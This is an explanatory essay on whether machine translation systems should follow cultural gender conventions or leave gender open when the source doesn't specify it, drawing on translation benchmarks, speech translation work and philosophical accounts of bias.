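# Gender in Translation: Should a System Mirror a Culture's Gender Conventions or Leave Gender Open?

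## Why translation can force a choice of gender

The Hungarian sentence *ő egy orvos* can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". *Orvos* means "doctor", *egy* is the article "a", and the pronoun *ő* is used for any person, man or woman. Hungarian grammar doesn't mark gender, so the speaker isn't deliberately withholding it. The English pronouns "he" and "she" do mark it, so a human translator or a machine translation system has to choose one of them or find a wording that avoids both, such as singular "they".

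Translators work from a source language into a target language. A person's gender is unspecified when the source text and its context don't show whether the person is a man, a woman or neither. People who build and judge translation systems disagree about what a good system should do in that case. It might follow the culture, by matching who actually does the person's job or how people usually speak of that job, or it might avoid adding a gender that the author never gave.

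In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) ran six short Hungarian sentences through Google Translate. Each began with *ő*, which can mean either "he" or "she". They entered the sentences together because Google had begun to show both a feminine and a masculine version when a user typed only one sentence. The output had "he" for a doctor, someone organising a conference and someone strong, and "she" for a babysitter, someone who cooks and someone beautiful.

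### Pronouns and nouns

In *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) sort languages into three groups by how much gender they build into words for people. Genderless languages, such as Finnish and Turkish, mark gender only in a few basic words like "sister" and "brother"; Hungarian is also genderless. Notional gender languages, such as English and Danish, add gendered pronouns and some pairs like "actor" and "actress". In grammatical gender languages, such as Spanish and Arabic, every noun belongs to a class, usually masculine or feminine, and the class of a noun that refers to a person generally follows that person's gender. Articles, adjectives and sometimes verbs must agree with the noun. The Turkish for "he/she is a good friend", *o iyi bir arkadaş*, does not mark gender. Spanish uses *él es un buen amigo* for a man and *ella es una buena amiga* for a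 woman, and only the verb is the same in both.

A translator may have to choose a gender when moving from a language that marks gender less to one that marks it more. In the Hungarian case, the pronoun forces the choice. A noun can also force it, as when the English "doctor" has to become either *Arzt* (a male doctor) or *Ärztin* (a female one) in German. Slator's *Bias in Machine Translation*, an article in the translation trade press, contrasts "She is our new doctor" with "I am your new doctor." A German translator can choose the right noun for the first from the sentence alone, but not for the second, because "I" has no gender in English. Adjectives can raise the same problem in French, where "happy" in "I am happy" is *heureux* for a man and *heureuse* for a woman.

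How easily a translator can avoid choosing a gender depends on the target language. English allows "they are a doctor", which only some readers find natural. It is harder in Greek, which has job nouns with a single form for men and women, but, as Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) note in *Assumed Identities*, the articles and pronouns around the noun often reveal the person's gender. In Spanish, a translator can leave gender open by rewording the sentence or using a new ending, such as *profesore* instead of *profesor* or *profesora*. Grammar therefore forces translators to decide how to handle gender, but they can sometimes work around the gendered forms.

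In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the linguist Roman Jakobson observed that a translator putting "I hired a worker" into Russian needs to know whether the worker was a man or a woman, because Russian has a different noun for each. An English speaker might find the question irrelevant or even indiscreet. Languages, he wrote, differ essentially in what they "must convey and not in what they may convey". English can express the worker's gender with an extra word, but Russian has to express it or use a roundabout phrase. Jakobson's own example of a roundabout phrase concerns number. In a language that distinguishes two brothers from more than two, "she has brothers" can be translated as "she has either two or more than two brothers", which keeps the meaning but sounds unnatural.

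Literary translators have faced the same problem. Daphne du Maurier never states the gender of the cook in her novel *Rebecca*. Savoldi and colleagues recount that translators into five languages with grammatical gender had to make the cook a man or a woman, though they could not determine the cook's gender even from the entire book.

### How a system comes to choose a form

Google Translate learned from hundreds of millions of existing translations on the web, according to *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018). A neural network learns from such pairs of sentences and their translations to give each possible translation a probability.

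Many of these pairs contain a gender that the source sentence lacks. The translator of a Hungarian novel may have written "she is a doctor" because the previous page introduced a woman. However, developers have usually cut their training texts into single sentence pairs and shuffled them, which removes that context. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada (2022), in *The Exacerbation of (Grammatical) Gender Stereotypes in English–Spanish Machine Translation*, point out that the system can learn only how often each gender appears from such pairs. They add that even when the sentence itself contains a clue, the system may not learn to use it. Context is also missing when someone enters an isolated sentence into the finished system.

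Suppose, then, that 70 of every 100 translations of *ő egy orvos* in the training text have "he" and 30 have "she". A well-trained system will give "he" a probability of about 0.7, but it will usually write "he" every time because of a separate step called decoding. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes the two stages. Developers first train a model of the probabilities, and the system then searches for the single most probable output. This search selects "he" every time, however small its majority. A system could instead sample, which means drawing its output at random in proportion to the probabilities, and it would then write "she" about 30 percent of the time.

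Developers have a sound reason to prefer the search, because they have long scored systems by their agreement with human translations. If human translators wrote "he" 70 percent of the time, a system that always writes "he" agrees with them in 70 percent of cases. A system that samples agrees in only 58 percent (0.7 × 0.7 for the cases where both have "he", plus 0.3 × 0.3 for the cases where both have "she"). *Machine Translation Weekly 11* (2019), a blog post, makes the same point, that the most frequent option is always the safest when a system has to guess.

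Large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind today's chatbots, learn somewhat differently. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) explains that they train mostly on ordinary text in one language at a time, and that translation is one of many tasks they can then perform on instruction. Google Translate moved to Google's Gemini models in December 2025, according to Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost*. Such models can take in a whole document, so they have more chances to find a clue to a person's gender. Without a clue they still work from probabilities, and *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, describes masculine forms as still their default. More capable models cannot remove the difficulty altogether, because they cannot recover a fact that is missing from the text. From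 this, Slator's article on bias concludes that the system has to ask the user. Its writer founded a tool that does this and so has a stake in the conclusion, but the premise is still true.

### Masculine default and stereotyped choice

This process produces two patterns. With a masculine default, the system uses a masculine form whenever gender is unspecified, so the engineer and the nurse both become "he". With a stereotyped choice, it uses the gender associated with the job or trait, so the engineer becomes "he" and the nurse "she". Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, acknowledged that Google's own product had made stereotyped choices, translating the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" in the masculine and the Turkish for "he/she is a nurse" in the feminine. In February 2025, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues got the same split when translating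 from Finnish with both Google Translate and DeepL.

The patterns look like different faults, but one rule can produce both. By the ordinary arithmetic of probability:

odds of "he" for a given job = odds of "he" overall × (frequency of the job in "he" sentences ÷ frequency of the job in "she" sentences)

Suppose the training text has three "he" sentences for every "she" sentence. A job that occurs at the same rate in both kinds of sentence has odds of 3 to 1 in favour of "he", so the system writes "he". A job that occurs at twice the rate in "she" sentences still has odds of 3 to 2 in favour of "he", so the system writes "he" even though the word is associated with women. The system writes "she" only if the job occurs at more than three times the rate in "she" sentences. A real network does not store counts like these, but the same logic applies. When the text mentions many more men than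 women, the system uses the masculine by default for most words and the feminine only for the few that are strongly stereotyped as female.

A single "he is a doctor" is therefore poor evidence of either pattern, because it is a correct translation that fits both. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues base their method on this point. They hold that no single translation of a gender-ambiguous job title is biased, but that one can judge how the choices are distributed over many sentences.

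### Three things that mirroring a culture can mean

People who defend a system's choices often say that it only mirrors the culture. That can mean at least three things.

Mirroring a culture's gender conventions can mean matching the actual shares of men and women in each job. If most of a country's plumbers are men, a system that writes "he" for a plumber reflects a fact that a census can establish. It can also mean matching what people believe. Many people think of a job as masculine because of the strength or temperament they associate with it, regardless of how many men do it. Farkas and Németh therefore treat perceived gender and workforce shares as separate measures. Finally, it can mean following the conventions of the language, such as the masculine generic, a masculine form that speakers use for people of any or unknown gender.

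A convention differs from the other two because someone who uses a masculine generic is not guessing the person's gender. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada give the example of the Spanish *profesores*: a writer may intend a mixed group of teachers, while a reader used to the double form *profesores y profesoras* pictures only men and can therefore take the writer's correct usage as a false statement.

Workforce shares, beliefs about who does a job, and rules of usage can favour different genders. For a nurse of unspecified gender in a Spanish text, shares and beliefs both favour the feminine *enfermera*, because most nurses are women and most people expect a nurse to be a woman. The masculine generic calls for *enfermero*. It is also not always clear which of the three explains a choice. Savoldi and colleagues mention that Danish speakers tend to use *han* ("he") when they speak of judges as a profession,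 although the noun *dommer* has no gender of its own. This probably reflects both a rule of usage and a belief about who becomes a judge.

A system trained on text does not reliably mirror any of the three. It reproduces its training text and then exaggerates it through the search. That text mixes old and new writing, in which authors followed different conventions, and older books show women more often as housewives than as colleagues. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada see no reason to expect the genders in such a collection to match those in the population. If someone claims that a system only mirrors the culture, the claim has to be checked, and the answer will depend on which of the three they meant.

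### Descriptive and normative standards

An evaluator compares the system's outputs with a reference distribution, a set of expected or desired gender shares. A descriptive standard judges outputs by how well they match some fact, such as workforce shares, common beliefs or usage. A normative standard judges them by how they ought to be, for example free of stereotypes or equal between genders. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between "predictive accuracy" and "normative correctness". Their normative standard is parity, which means using masculine and feminine forms equally often when gender is unspecified. A normative standard can also do without shares and require only that the translation give no gender where the source gave none.

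The labels can mislead because adopting a descriptive standard means taking a position on whether a system should match the census. Unlike whether the system does match it, that is not a question of fact.

Those who favour a descriptive standard point out that most jobs do not divide evenly between men and women. Farkas and Németh reject the proposal that an unbiased system would use "he" and "she" equally often, since a departure from 50:50 may only reflect the social world. They keep the word "bias" for a system that amplifies the segregation already present in the labour market. The descriptive case also assumes that the doctor in a sentence is usually an actual person whose gender the translator does not know, so a guess that follows the known shares will be right more often than a coin toss. A similar argument applies to conventions, since readers of Spanish expect Spanish as its speakers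 write it, and a system that departs from their usage puts its developers' preferences in place of theirs. On this view, it is not a translator's job to reform the labour market or the grammar.

Those who favour a normative standard reply that frequency does not settle how a system may treat people. Savoldi and colleagues focus on harm, calling a system biased when it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups. A system that turns nearly every professional into a man makes women less visible, and one that reserves the less prestigious titles for women repeats a stereotype to millions of users. A woman who translates her own biography must spend time correcting masculine forms. Accurate statistics do not remove these harms, and the shares they report may be the product of past exclusion. If 70 percent of doctors are men, the best guess is "he" every time,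 and every mistake falls on the other 30 percent. People on this side disagree about the remedy. Parity spreads the mistakes more evenly but does not prevent them, and it leaves out people who are neither men nor women. Neutral forms, as Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues explain, aim to avoid assuming a gender.

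## Working out what the source says about gender

The two sides disagree only about people whose gender the source leaves unspecified. If the source calls a doctor "she", a translation that makes her a man is wrong by both descriptive and normative standards, because the source has already given her gender. An evaluator therefore has to work out first whose gender the source gives, and count any wrong form for those people as an error.

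A sentence can specify one person's gender and leave another's open. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses the example "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." The word "her" shows that the doctor is a woman, but nothing shows whether the nurse is a man or a woman. A Spanish translation with *el doctor* and *la enfermera* gets the doctor's gender wrong and makes a disputable choice about the nurse's. An evaluator should therefore check whether the source specifies gender for each person separately, rather than classify the sentence as a whole.

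### Words in the sentence

The best evidence of a person's gender is a word that carries gender in its meaning or grammar, such as "her" or "mother". Languages differ in which words do this. *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* (2023) describes a Hindi test sentence in which someone talks about a friend. One verb ending shows the speaker's gender, while *mera* or *meri* ("my") and a second verb, *karta* or *karti*, show the friend's. The English translation keeps only the friend's gender, so someone who read only the English would wrongly conclude that the Hindi leaves the speaker's gender open.

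Stanovsky and colleagues built a test set, WinoMT, from 3,888 English sentences like the one about the doctor and the nurse, each with a pronoun that refers to one of the people mentioned. The pronoun is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and neutral in 240. Roughly half of the men and women have a role that fits the stereotype for their gender, and the rest have one that goes against it. A program finds the word for that person in the translation, identifies its gender from its form and compares it with the English. In 2019 Google Translate got the gender right in 53.1 percent of sentences in Spanish and 39.6 percent in Italian. All the systems tested did better when the role fitted the stereotype.

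Almost all of these failures are errors by anyone's standard, because the pronoun had already shown the person's gender. WinoMT mostly measures whether a system uses a clue, so a high score is little evidence of what the system does without one. In the example above, the program checks only the doctor's gender. Stanovsky and colleagues give a valid translation with *la doctora* and *la enfermera*, which would count as correct even though nothing in the source shows that the nurse is a woman.

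A word that only suggests a gender is not evidence of it. Stanovsky and colleagues also tried putting "pretty" before the women in their sentences and "handsome" before the men. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1 to 63.5 percent in Spanish and from 37.7 to 48.9 percent in Russian. The pronoun already gave the gender, so the adjective should have made no difference, and the system was relying on an association between prettiness and women. People rely on such associations too. Currey, Nădejde and colleagues report in *MT-GenEval* (2022) that they asked an annotator to rewrite a sentence about a woman who had trained as a nurse so that it described a man. The annotator changed "nurse" to "male nurse", although the instructions forbade it and "nurse" has no gender in English.

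### Earlier sentences

MT-GenEval, a test set for translation from English into eight languages, covers only people whose gender the input makes explicit. Currey and colleagues leave out people whose gender is ambiguous because more than one translation is valid. But whether a person's gender is ambiguous depends on how much text counts as the input. One of their sentences begins "The librarian is then run over by a car", and on its own it allows either *el bibliotecario* or *la bibliotecaria* in Spanish. The sentence before it refers to the librarian as "him" and "he", so only *el bibliotecario* is correct.

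Part of the test set has 1,100 such sentences, each with the earlier text that settles the gender. Half are about women and half about men, with the same mix of stereotypically female, stereotypically male and neutral jobs in each half. A system that ignores the earlier text and goes by the job alone will therefore be right half the time, whether it always uses the masculine or follows the stereotype. When professional translators judged three commercial systems in 2022, the scores ran from 50.5 percent in Arabic to 61.3 percent in Hindi, so the systems were barely using the earlier text. *MT-GenEval* suggests that the points above 50 may come from other words in the sentence that tend to go with one gender.

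Systems now often receive much more context. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a system for translating into Arabic dialects that gives a language model the earlier turns of the conversation and the genders of the speaker and the person addressed. An evaluator should record what the system received. If a tester pastes in only the sentence about the car, *la bibliotecaria* is still wrong for a reader of the full story, but the system guessed wrong without misreading anything.

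The agreement about wrong forms doesn't extend to missing ones. To score a translation, MT-GenEval compares it with two reference translations that differ only in gender:

wrong-gender words = words in the wrong-gender reference that do not occur in the correct reference

The translation fails if it contains any wrong-gender word, such as *bibliotecaria*. A translation that avoids gender passes, and Currey and colleagues told their translators not to add gender where it would sound unnatural. In their development data, about 15 percent of the Hindi references and 11 percent of the Italian and Spanish ones show no gender, although the English does. *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) is stricter and requires that a reader of the Hindi still be able to recover any gender that is stated in the English. Polite forms in Hindi can hide that gender, so a fluent sentence can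 pass the first test and fail the second, which is why wrong gender and lost gender are best counted separately.

### Names

Currey and colleagues excluded sentences with first names, since systems associate names with a gender and this would make the results harder to interpret. The *ConGA* guidelines treat a person's gender as ambiguous when the only clue is a name, because naming customs differ between cultures and a name may not match the pronouns a person uses. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. In one *ConGA* example, Lindsay Malloy is labelled ambiguous, while Brendan, whom the sentence also calls "him", is labelled masculine.

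This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it is stricter than ordinary practice. Few translators into Italian would hesitate to use the feminine form for "Maria is a teacher", and most readers would take a masculine form there for a mistake. A name like Maria is far more reliable evidence of gender than a job title, but it is still statistical evidence, based on how often people with that name are women. An evaluator who accepts names as evidence has to decide how reliable a name must be, and should state that threshold.

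### The speaker's voice

English speakers of any gender say "I went", but in Hindi a man says *gaya* and a woman says *gayi*. In September 2026 the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Indore presented HGAST, a tool that corrects such verbs in the output of existing speech translation systems. According to Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026), the tool detects the speaker's gender from the voice, works out which verb form that gender requires, uses a language model to substitute it, and checks that the meaning and grammar are otherwise unchanged. Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026), based on a news agency report, puts accuracy for female speakers at up to 98.88 percent in Hindi and 100 percent in Marathi. These figures come from press coverage rather than a research paper, and "up to" gives only the best result.

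HGAST treats the voice as part of the source, and there is a good case for doing so, since the system translates a recording that includes the voice. Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues, in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, count vocal characteristics among the essential information that a system loses if it transcribes speech before translating it. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) applies this view in its scoring by instructing an automatic judge to determine the speaker's gender from the voice and to give a low score to a translation whose gender is wrong or ambiguous. A woman whose speech is translated with the masculine *gaya* also has good reason to complain, even though her English words didn't specify her gender.

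The objection is that a speaker's voice usually, but not always, indicates their gender. Gaido, Fucci and colleagues, in *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models*, call vocal traits "possibly-misleading" and prefer to supply the speaker's gender to the system separately. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) accepts that vocal cues don't work for everyone, citing transgender people and children as examples. Its system has an automatic mode that uses the audio, but the user can choose masculine or feminine forms instead. High average accuracy doesn't answer the objection, because a detector that is right for 99 speakers in a hundred may still give the remaining speaker the wrong form every time.

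MuST-SHE, a collection of about 1,000 extracts from TED talks for each language pair, includes sentences whose words don't give the speaker's gender. Descriptions of the test set differ on where that information can be found. According to VentureBeat's *new benchmark measures gender bias in speech translation systems*, it comes from the audio. Currey and colleagues say it is only in the accompanying data about the speaker.

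It is also hard to tell whether a system uses the speaker's voice to choose a gender. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2026) found that speech translation models can use the audio to override a strong preference for the masculine. The more accurate model used words like "I" to connect a gendered word with the speaker, and it drew on the whole range of frequencies instead of pitch alone. But in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) found that newer designs fail to capture the speaker's gender and default to the masculine more often. A system might also choose a gender based on what the speaker talks about, and *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) sets out a test that separates this influence from that of the voice.

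For most speakers, voice is good evidence of gender. Changing *gaya* to *gayi* when the speaker sounds like a woman will probably misgender fewer people than defaulting to the masculine. But it is still a guess, because a voice doesn't specify gender the way "she" does. If the speaker has stated a gender, the system should use that instead. The speaker's voice also gives no information about the gender of other people they mention.

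### Facts about a known person

"Marie Curie was a scientist" contains no gendered word apart from the name, yet the Italian translation should use the feminine *scienziata*. The *ConGA* guidelines allow this as an exception to their rule on names when a sentence gives the full name of a well-known public figure and an outside source, such as a biography or documented pronouns, confirms the person's gender. Like workforce shares, this evidence comes from outside the text, but it is about the person in the sentence rather than other people.

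Few people dispute this kind of evidence as long as the evaluator has identified the right person. "Curie won a Nobel Prize," for example, could refer to Marie or her husband Pierre. Information that users give about themselves works the same way, and is safer because nobody has to look it up.

### What systems do with ambiguous people

WinoMT and MT-GenEval provide little information about people whose gender is unspecified. *ConGA* labels these people and counts how they are translated. Its English sentences come from a dataset derived from MuST-SHE. A linguist marked each mention of a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and numbered the people so that each could be followed into the translation. In the Italian, the linguist marked words that show a gender, such as *convinto* ("convinced", of a man), but not words that don't, such as *sensibile* ("sensitive").

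Of the 1,559 labels in the English, 909 (58 percent) were ambiguous. Two systems translated the sentences into Italian: mBART, an older translation model, and TowerLLM, a language model tuned for translation. The table shows how they rendered the people who could be matched across the two languages.

| English → Italian | TowerLLM | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine or feminine, kept | 277 | 253 |
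| Feminine → masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Masculine → feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Ambiguous → masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous → feminine | 35 | 29 |

Where the English gave a gender, TowerLLM got it wrong in 8 of 285 cases, or about 3 percent, and mBART in 27 of 280, or about 10 percent. Where the English was ambiguous and the Italian showed a gender, TowerLLM used the masculine 86 percent of the time and mBART 88 percent. A single score would hide that TowerLLM is much better at following gender clues but uses the masculine almost as often as mBART when there are none. *ConGA* also reports that only 31.8 percent of TowerLLM's masculine forms were correct, but that calculation counts every masculine form for an ambiguous person as an error.

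The guidelines call only changes between masculine and feminine "errors", and use "bias" for the lopsided choice of gender for people whose gender is ambiguous. Some of those choices are wrong even without a standard for which gender to use. TowerLLM translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" with the feminine *asciutta* for "dry" and the masculine *bravo* for "nice", so the same person changes gender mid-sentence.

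The counts of 215 and 221 masculine forms need careful interpretation for two reasons. First, the guidelines do not treat the masculine as neutral, so they mark *convinti*, said of an unspecified "they", as masculine. Someone who accepts the masculine generic would not count it as a choice of gender. Second, the sentences come from talks. *ConGA* works from the text, where an "I" without other clues is ambiguous, but the audience could see and hear the speaker. An evaluator who counts the voice as part of the source would move some of these speakers out of the ambiguous group.

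### Sorting the people in a text

An evaluator can sort each person in a source text as follows.

1. Look for a word that gives the person's gender, first in the sentence and then in the rest of the text that the system received. If there is one, the gender is specified.
2. If there is none, look for a reliable fact about this particular person, such as a gender the user has supplied or a public figure's biography. This also makes the gender specified.
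3. If the only evidence is a name or a voice, put the person in a separate contested group and note which it is. Results can then be given with and without that group.
4. Treat everyone else as unspecified. Jobs, traits and adjectives like "pretty" don't count as evidence.

| Class | Example | Judging the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | The doctor in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her" | *El doctor* is an error |
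| Contested | A speaker who sounds like a woman and says "I went" | *Gaya* is an error only if the voice counts as part of the source |
| Unspecified | The nurse in the same sentence as the doctor | *La enfermera* and *el enfermero* are both possible, and the verdict depends on the standard |

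## Deciding what a translation should be faithful to

A Spanish translator of "The doctor asked the nurse to help her" cannot tell the nurse's gender from the sentence. People can defend *la enfermera* as accurate because most nurses are women, or defend a wording without gender as accurate because the English doesn't specify the nurse's gender. Much of the argument about gender in translation is about what a translation has to represent accurately, and whether it should be judged on anything besides accuracy.

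### Accuracy and correctness

In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) draw much the same distinction between the descriptive and the normative. They call a system's output descriptively accurate if it depicts how things are, and normatively correct if it reflects how they ought to be.

They explain the difference with an imaginary camera, the iBlur, which blurs whatever is morally objectionable in a scene. If someone robs a shop, the iBlur blurs the robber's face, which an ordinary camera would record, and the police lose the evidence they need. We expect people to behave well, but we expect a camera to depict what is in front of it, and even someone who cares only about justice has reason to want the accurate picture. The same goes for an audio recording of a boss who makes sexist remarks.

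Deery and Bailey ask only for enough accuracy in a relevant respect, and a system can be accurate in one respect but not in another. Their example is word embeddings, which represent words as points in a mathematical space, with words that people use in similar ways placed close together. In 2016 researchers found that such a model completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". That answer is accurate about how people write but not about what the words mean, since the meaning of "woman" has nothing to do with keeping house.

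The two virtues combine in four ways, to which Deery and Bailey give names:

| | Normatively correct | Normatively incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptively accurate | Utopia-land | Dilemma-land |
| Descriptively inaccurate | Fantasy-land | Disaster-land |

In Utopia-land, a model's outputs are accurate and free of prejudice, which is possible only when people no longer express prejudice in the text it learns from. In Fantasy-land the outputs are free of prejudice but inaccurate, and in Disaster-land they are both prejudiced and inaccurate. The hard choice arises only in Dilemma-land, where a model gives prejudiced outputs because it is accurate. Removing the prejudice, known as debiasing, makes the model less accurate, but leaving the model alone spreads the prejudice.

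Anyone who defends a model on grounds of accuracy first has to show that it is accurate. Deery and Bailey make this point about image search. In 2018 women led 5 percent of Fortune 500 companies, and Google changed its image results for "CEO" to include more women. The change could hide a real disparity from someone who wants to correct it. But Deery and Bailey doubt that the search results were accurate to begin with, and if they weren't, the change didn't sacrifice accuracy.

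A translation system that writes "he" for every doctor fails the same test. Its outputs misrepresent the workforce, so by that measure they belong in Disaster-land. One could still argue that each "he" is the best guess about an individual doctor, but that argument needs a different defence from the claim that the system mirrors society.

### What debiasing loses and what it saves

Deery and Bailey describe how a model can make a prejudice more common. The model learns the prejudice from its training text and repeats it to far more people than wrote that text. People are more likely to believe a claim and pass it on when it is repeated, and some of what they then write becomes training text for the next model. But debiasing can conceal that a prejudice exists. It can also make a model represent usage less accurately, and so do worse at tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable.

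Deery and Bailey therefore prefer to correct a model's outputs rather than change the model itself. They compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, where the panel may keep its prejudices about women violinists but cannot act on them. Attempts to remove bias from models also have a poor record. Deery and Bailey cite work by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, who found that one such method mostly hid the bias, and add that the people who supervise the process may introduce their own prejudices.

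How much a system should correct sexist language depends on its task. A speech recogniser has to transcribe "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave" exactly as dictated, but a chatbot should never give that sentence as its answer when someone asks how obedient a wife should be. Translation is close to speech recognition, because the translation of a sexist sentence should be sexist too, and Deery and Bailey see only limited scope for correction in translation.

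That seems right about prejudice in the source. But when a system turns *ő egy orvos* into "he is a doctor", the system supplies the gender, and a reader loses little if it is removed. A single "he" is no evidence of how many doctors are men. It may even mislead someone studying Hungarian attitudes into thinking the author took the doctor for a man. The useful evidence of prejudice is in the model's probabilities, which researchers can still examine after a developer changes the outputs. So the information that debiasing would remove matters much less in translation than in image search.

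### Matching the world is also a value judgement

Yun, Wagner and Heilinger (2024), in *It is not About Bias but Discrimination*, adopt the four lands but deny that any of them is value-free. Even an evaluator who compares outputs with labour statistics assumes that a system should reproduce the status quo.

The evaluator must also judge which figures to use. A translation from English into Spanish could match the figures for nurses in Spain, in Mexico or in the author's country of residence. If the evaluator compares outputs with people's opinions instead, the judges could be experts, students or low-paid online workers. Yun and colleagues call such choices political because the chosen source gains authority over how the system represents people.

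Matching the workforce could still be a good value judgement. Someone might defend it because it reduces wrong guesses, but they would have to argue for it, as the other side does, rather than present it as value-free. Yun and colleagues think that, in language models, the risk of perpetuating prejudice outweighs the benefit of leaving it visible, though they would like to see research that compares the two.

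Yun and colleagues also ask why bias matters. They draw on the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, who holds that discrimination is wrong when and because it is demeaning, whereas most critics of bias point to its harmful effects. Treating people differently is often harmless, as when insurers charge young drivers more or museums charge students less. An act demeans people if it expresses that they have lower worth and whoever does it has enough power that the message could lower those people's standing. It can be demeaning even if their standing doesn't fall and nobody meant to demean them. On this account, some bias wrongs people whatever its effects.

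Yun and colleagues apply the account to stories by GPT-3, an early large language model. Researchers had found that female characters in its stories tended to be associated with family, emotions and body parts, and male characters with politics, war, sport and crime. Yun and colleagues argue that such stories assign women a lower status, and that language models have the power to do this because so many applications rely on them.

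The account is harder to apply to a translation. "She is a nurse" demeans nobody, but regularly turning doctors into men and nurses into women might, given how long women were kept from becoming doctors and steered towards nursing. A masculine default expresses something different, that a man is the standard case. People disagree about whether this use of the masculine is an insult or a habit of grammar. It also matters whose message it is. A translator who faithfully renders a demeaning sentence passes on the author's message, but when a system adds a gender, that message doesn't come from the author.

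Other philosophers reject Hellman's starting point. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Yun and colleagues also discuss, holds that discrimination is wrong when it makes people worse off. An evaluator who agrees with him needs evidence that gendered translations harm someone, while one who agrees with Hellman needs an argument about what the translations express.

### Evidence about a group and assumptions about a person

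Even if the statistics are right and nobody demeans anyone, it may be wrong to assume that a particular nurse is a woman. The philosopher Rima Basu, in a passage that Deery and Bailey quote, imagines a place where, because of past discrimination, skin colour is a very good indicator that someone is a member of staff. It seems wrong to take someone for staff on that basis, but ignoring the evidence risks a false belief. Basu reports that some philosophers have concluded that this is a tragic dilemma with no solution.

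Others try to dissolve it by holding that the standards for a justified belief depend partly on what is morally at stake. The same odds might then justify a belief about the colour of an apple but not a belief about a person. *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, by Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, attributes this view to Basu among others.

A translator can often avoid the conflict more simply. Knowing the statistics about nurses does not require anyone to form a belief about a particular nurse. Basu's observer could ask the person or wait to find out, and a translator can ask the user or write "they". The conflict fully returns only when the target language has no acceptable way to leave gender open, because the translator must then choose a gender that the evidence about this person does not support.

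Rudolph and colleagues also explain how a true generalisation can lead to bias. About 85 percent of nurses in the United States were women in 2017, so a model that linked nurses with female pronouns 95 percent of the time would exaggerate the share. A rate of 85 percent would be accurate, but the share depends on social arrangements that vary by place and change over time, so it is a poor guide to a text set in another country or century. Even a true and stable generalisation can be unfair to apply to an individual. Women are on average shorter than men, but a coach who leaves a woman out of the basketball team for that reason treats her unfairly, since she may be tall or an excellent player.

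Accurate statistics from the right time and place can correct a system that exaggerates the share of men or women in a job or borrows it from another time or place. But it would still be unfair to judge Jan by the average woman. The analogy with translation is imperfect, since a translator who chooses a pronoun doesn't deny anyone a place on a team. It is closest when the text is about a real person, as in a reference letter or a biography, where the translation may describe a woman as a man because most people in her job are men.

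### Why each side finds the other biased

In an excerpt from his book *Bias* in Princeton Alumni Weekly, the philosopher Thomas Kelly traces the word to lawn bowls, where a lead weight on one side of the ball made it curve away from a straight path. Kelly (2022) understands objectionable bias as a systematic departure from an objective norm or standard of correctness, which excludes random slips. On this account, nobody can identify a bias without some idea of what the system should have done.

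A system might write "she" for 85 of every 100 nurses of unspecified gender in a country where 85 percent of nurses are women. An evaluator who thinks outputs should match the workforce finds no bias. A colleague who thinks the pronouns should be split evenly finds a 35-point bias toward "she". If the developer changes the system to use each pronoun half the time, the first evaluator finds a 35-point bias and the second finds none. They agree on the counts but disagree about what the outputs should match, so testing more sentences will not settle the disagreement.

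Each will probably also think the other is a biased judge, since each sees the other's verdicts as systematically wrong. Kelly calls attributions of bias perspectival for this reason. People also tend to think they are less biased than others, and his account suggests that this is because they check their own judgements against their own norms and find that the two agree.

The two evaluators need not both be right, because Kelly requires a genuine norm, not merely a convention or a personal preference. Counting outputs can show whether a departure from a norm is systematic, but the evaluator and her colleague disagree about whether a translation system ought to match the workforce, and they can give each other reasons for their views. The requirement also affects arguments from usage. A system that always uses the masculine generic follows a long-standing convention of Spanish, but this clears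 it of bias only if translators ought to follow that convention.

Kelly's account may cover too much. *Bias*, a critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a basketball referee who always calls the wrong foul in a certain situation, equally often against both teams. He departs systematically from the rules, but he seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly replies to such examples that he wants to capture the important idea behind the word and can accept some mismatch with ordinary use. Even so, a system that turned every *ő* into "it" would make a systematic error without favouring any gender, so an evaluator who reports gender bias should also check that the system treats men and women differently without a relevant reason.

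A rival theory, the functional view, which the philosopher Johnson developed alongside Louise Antony, does not treat bias as inherently blameworthy. Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024) describes bias as whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open. For example, people see a shaded circle on a flat page as a bump or a hollow because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. The assumption usually serves them well. Without some assumptions, neither a person nor a learning program could draw any conclusion that went beyond the data.

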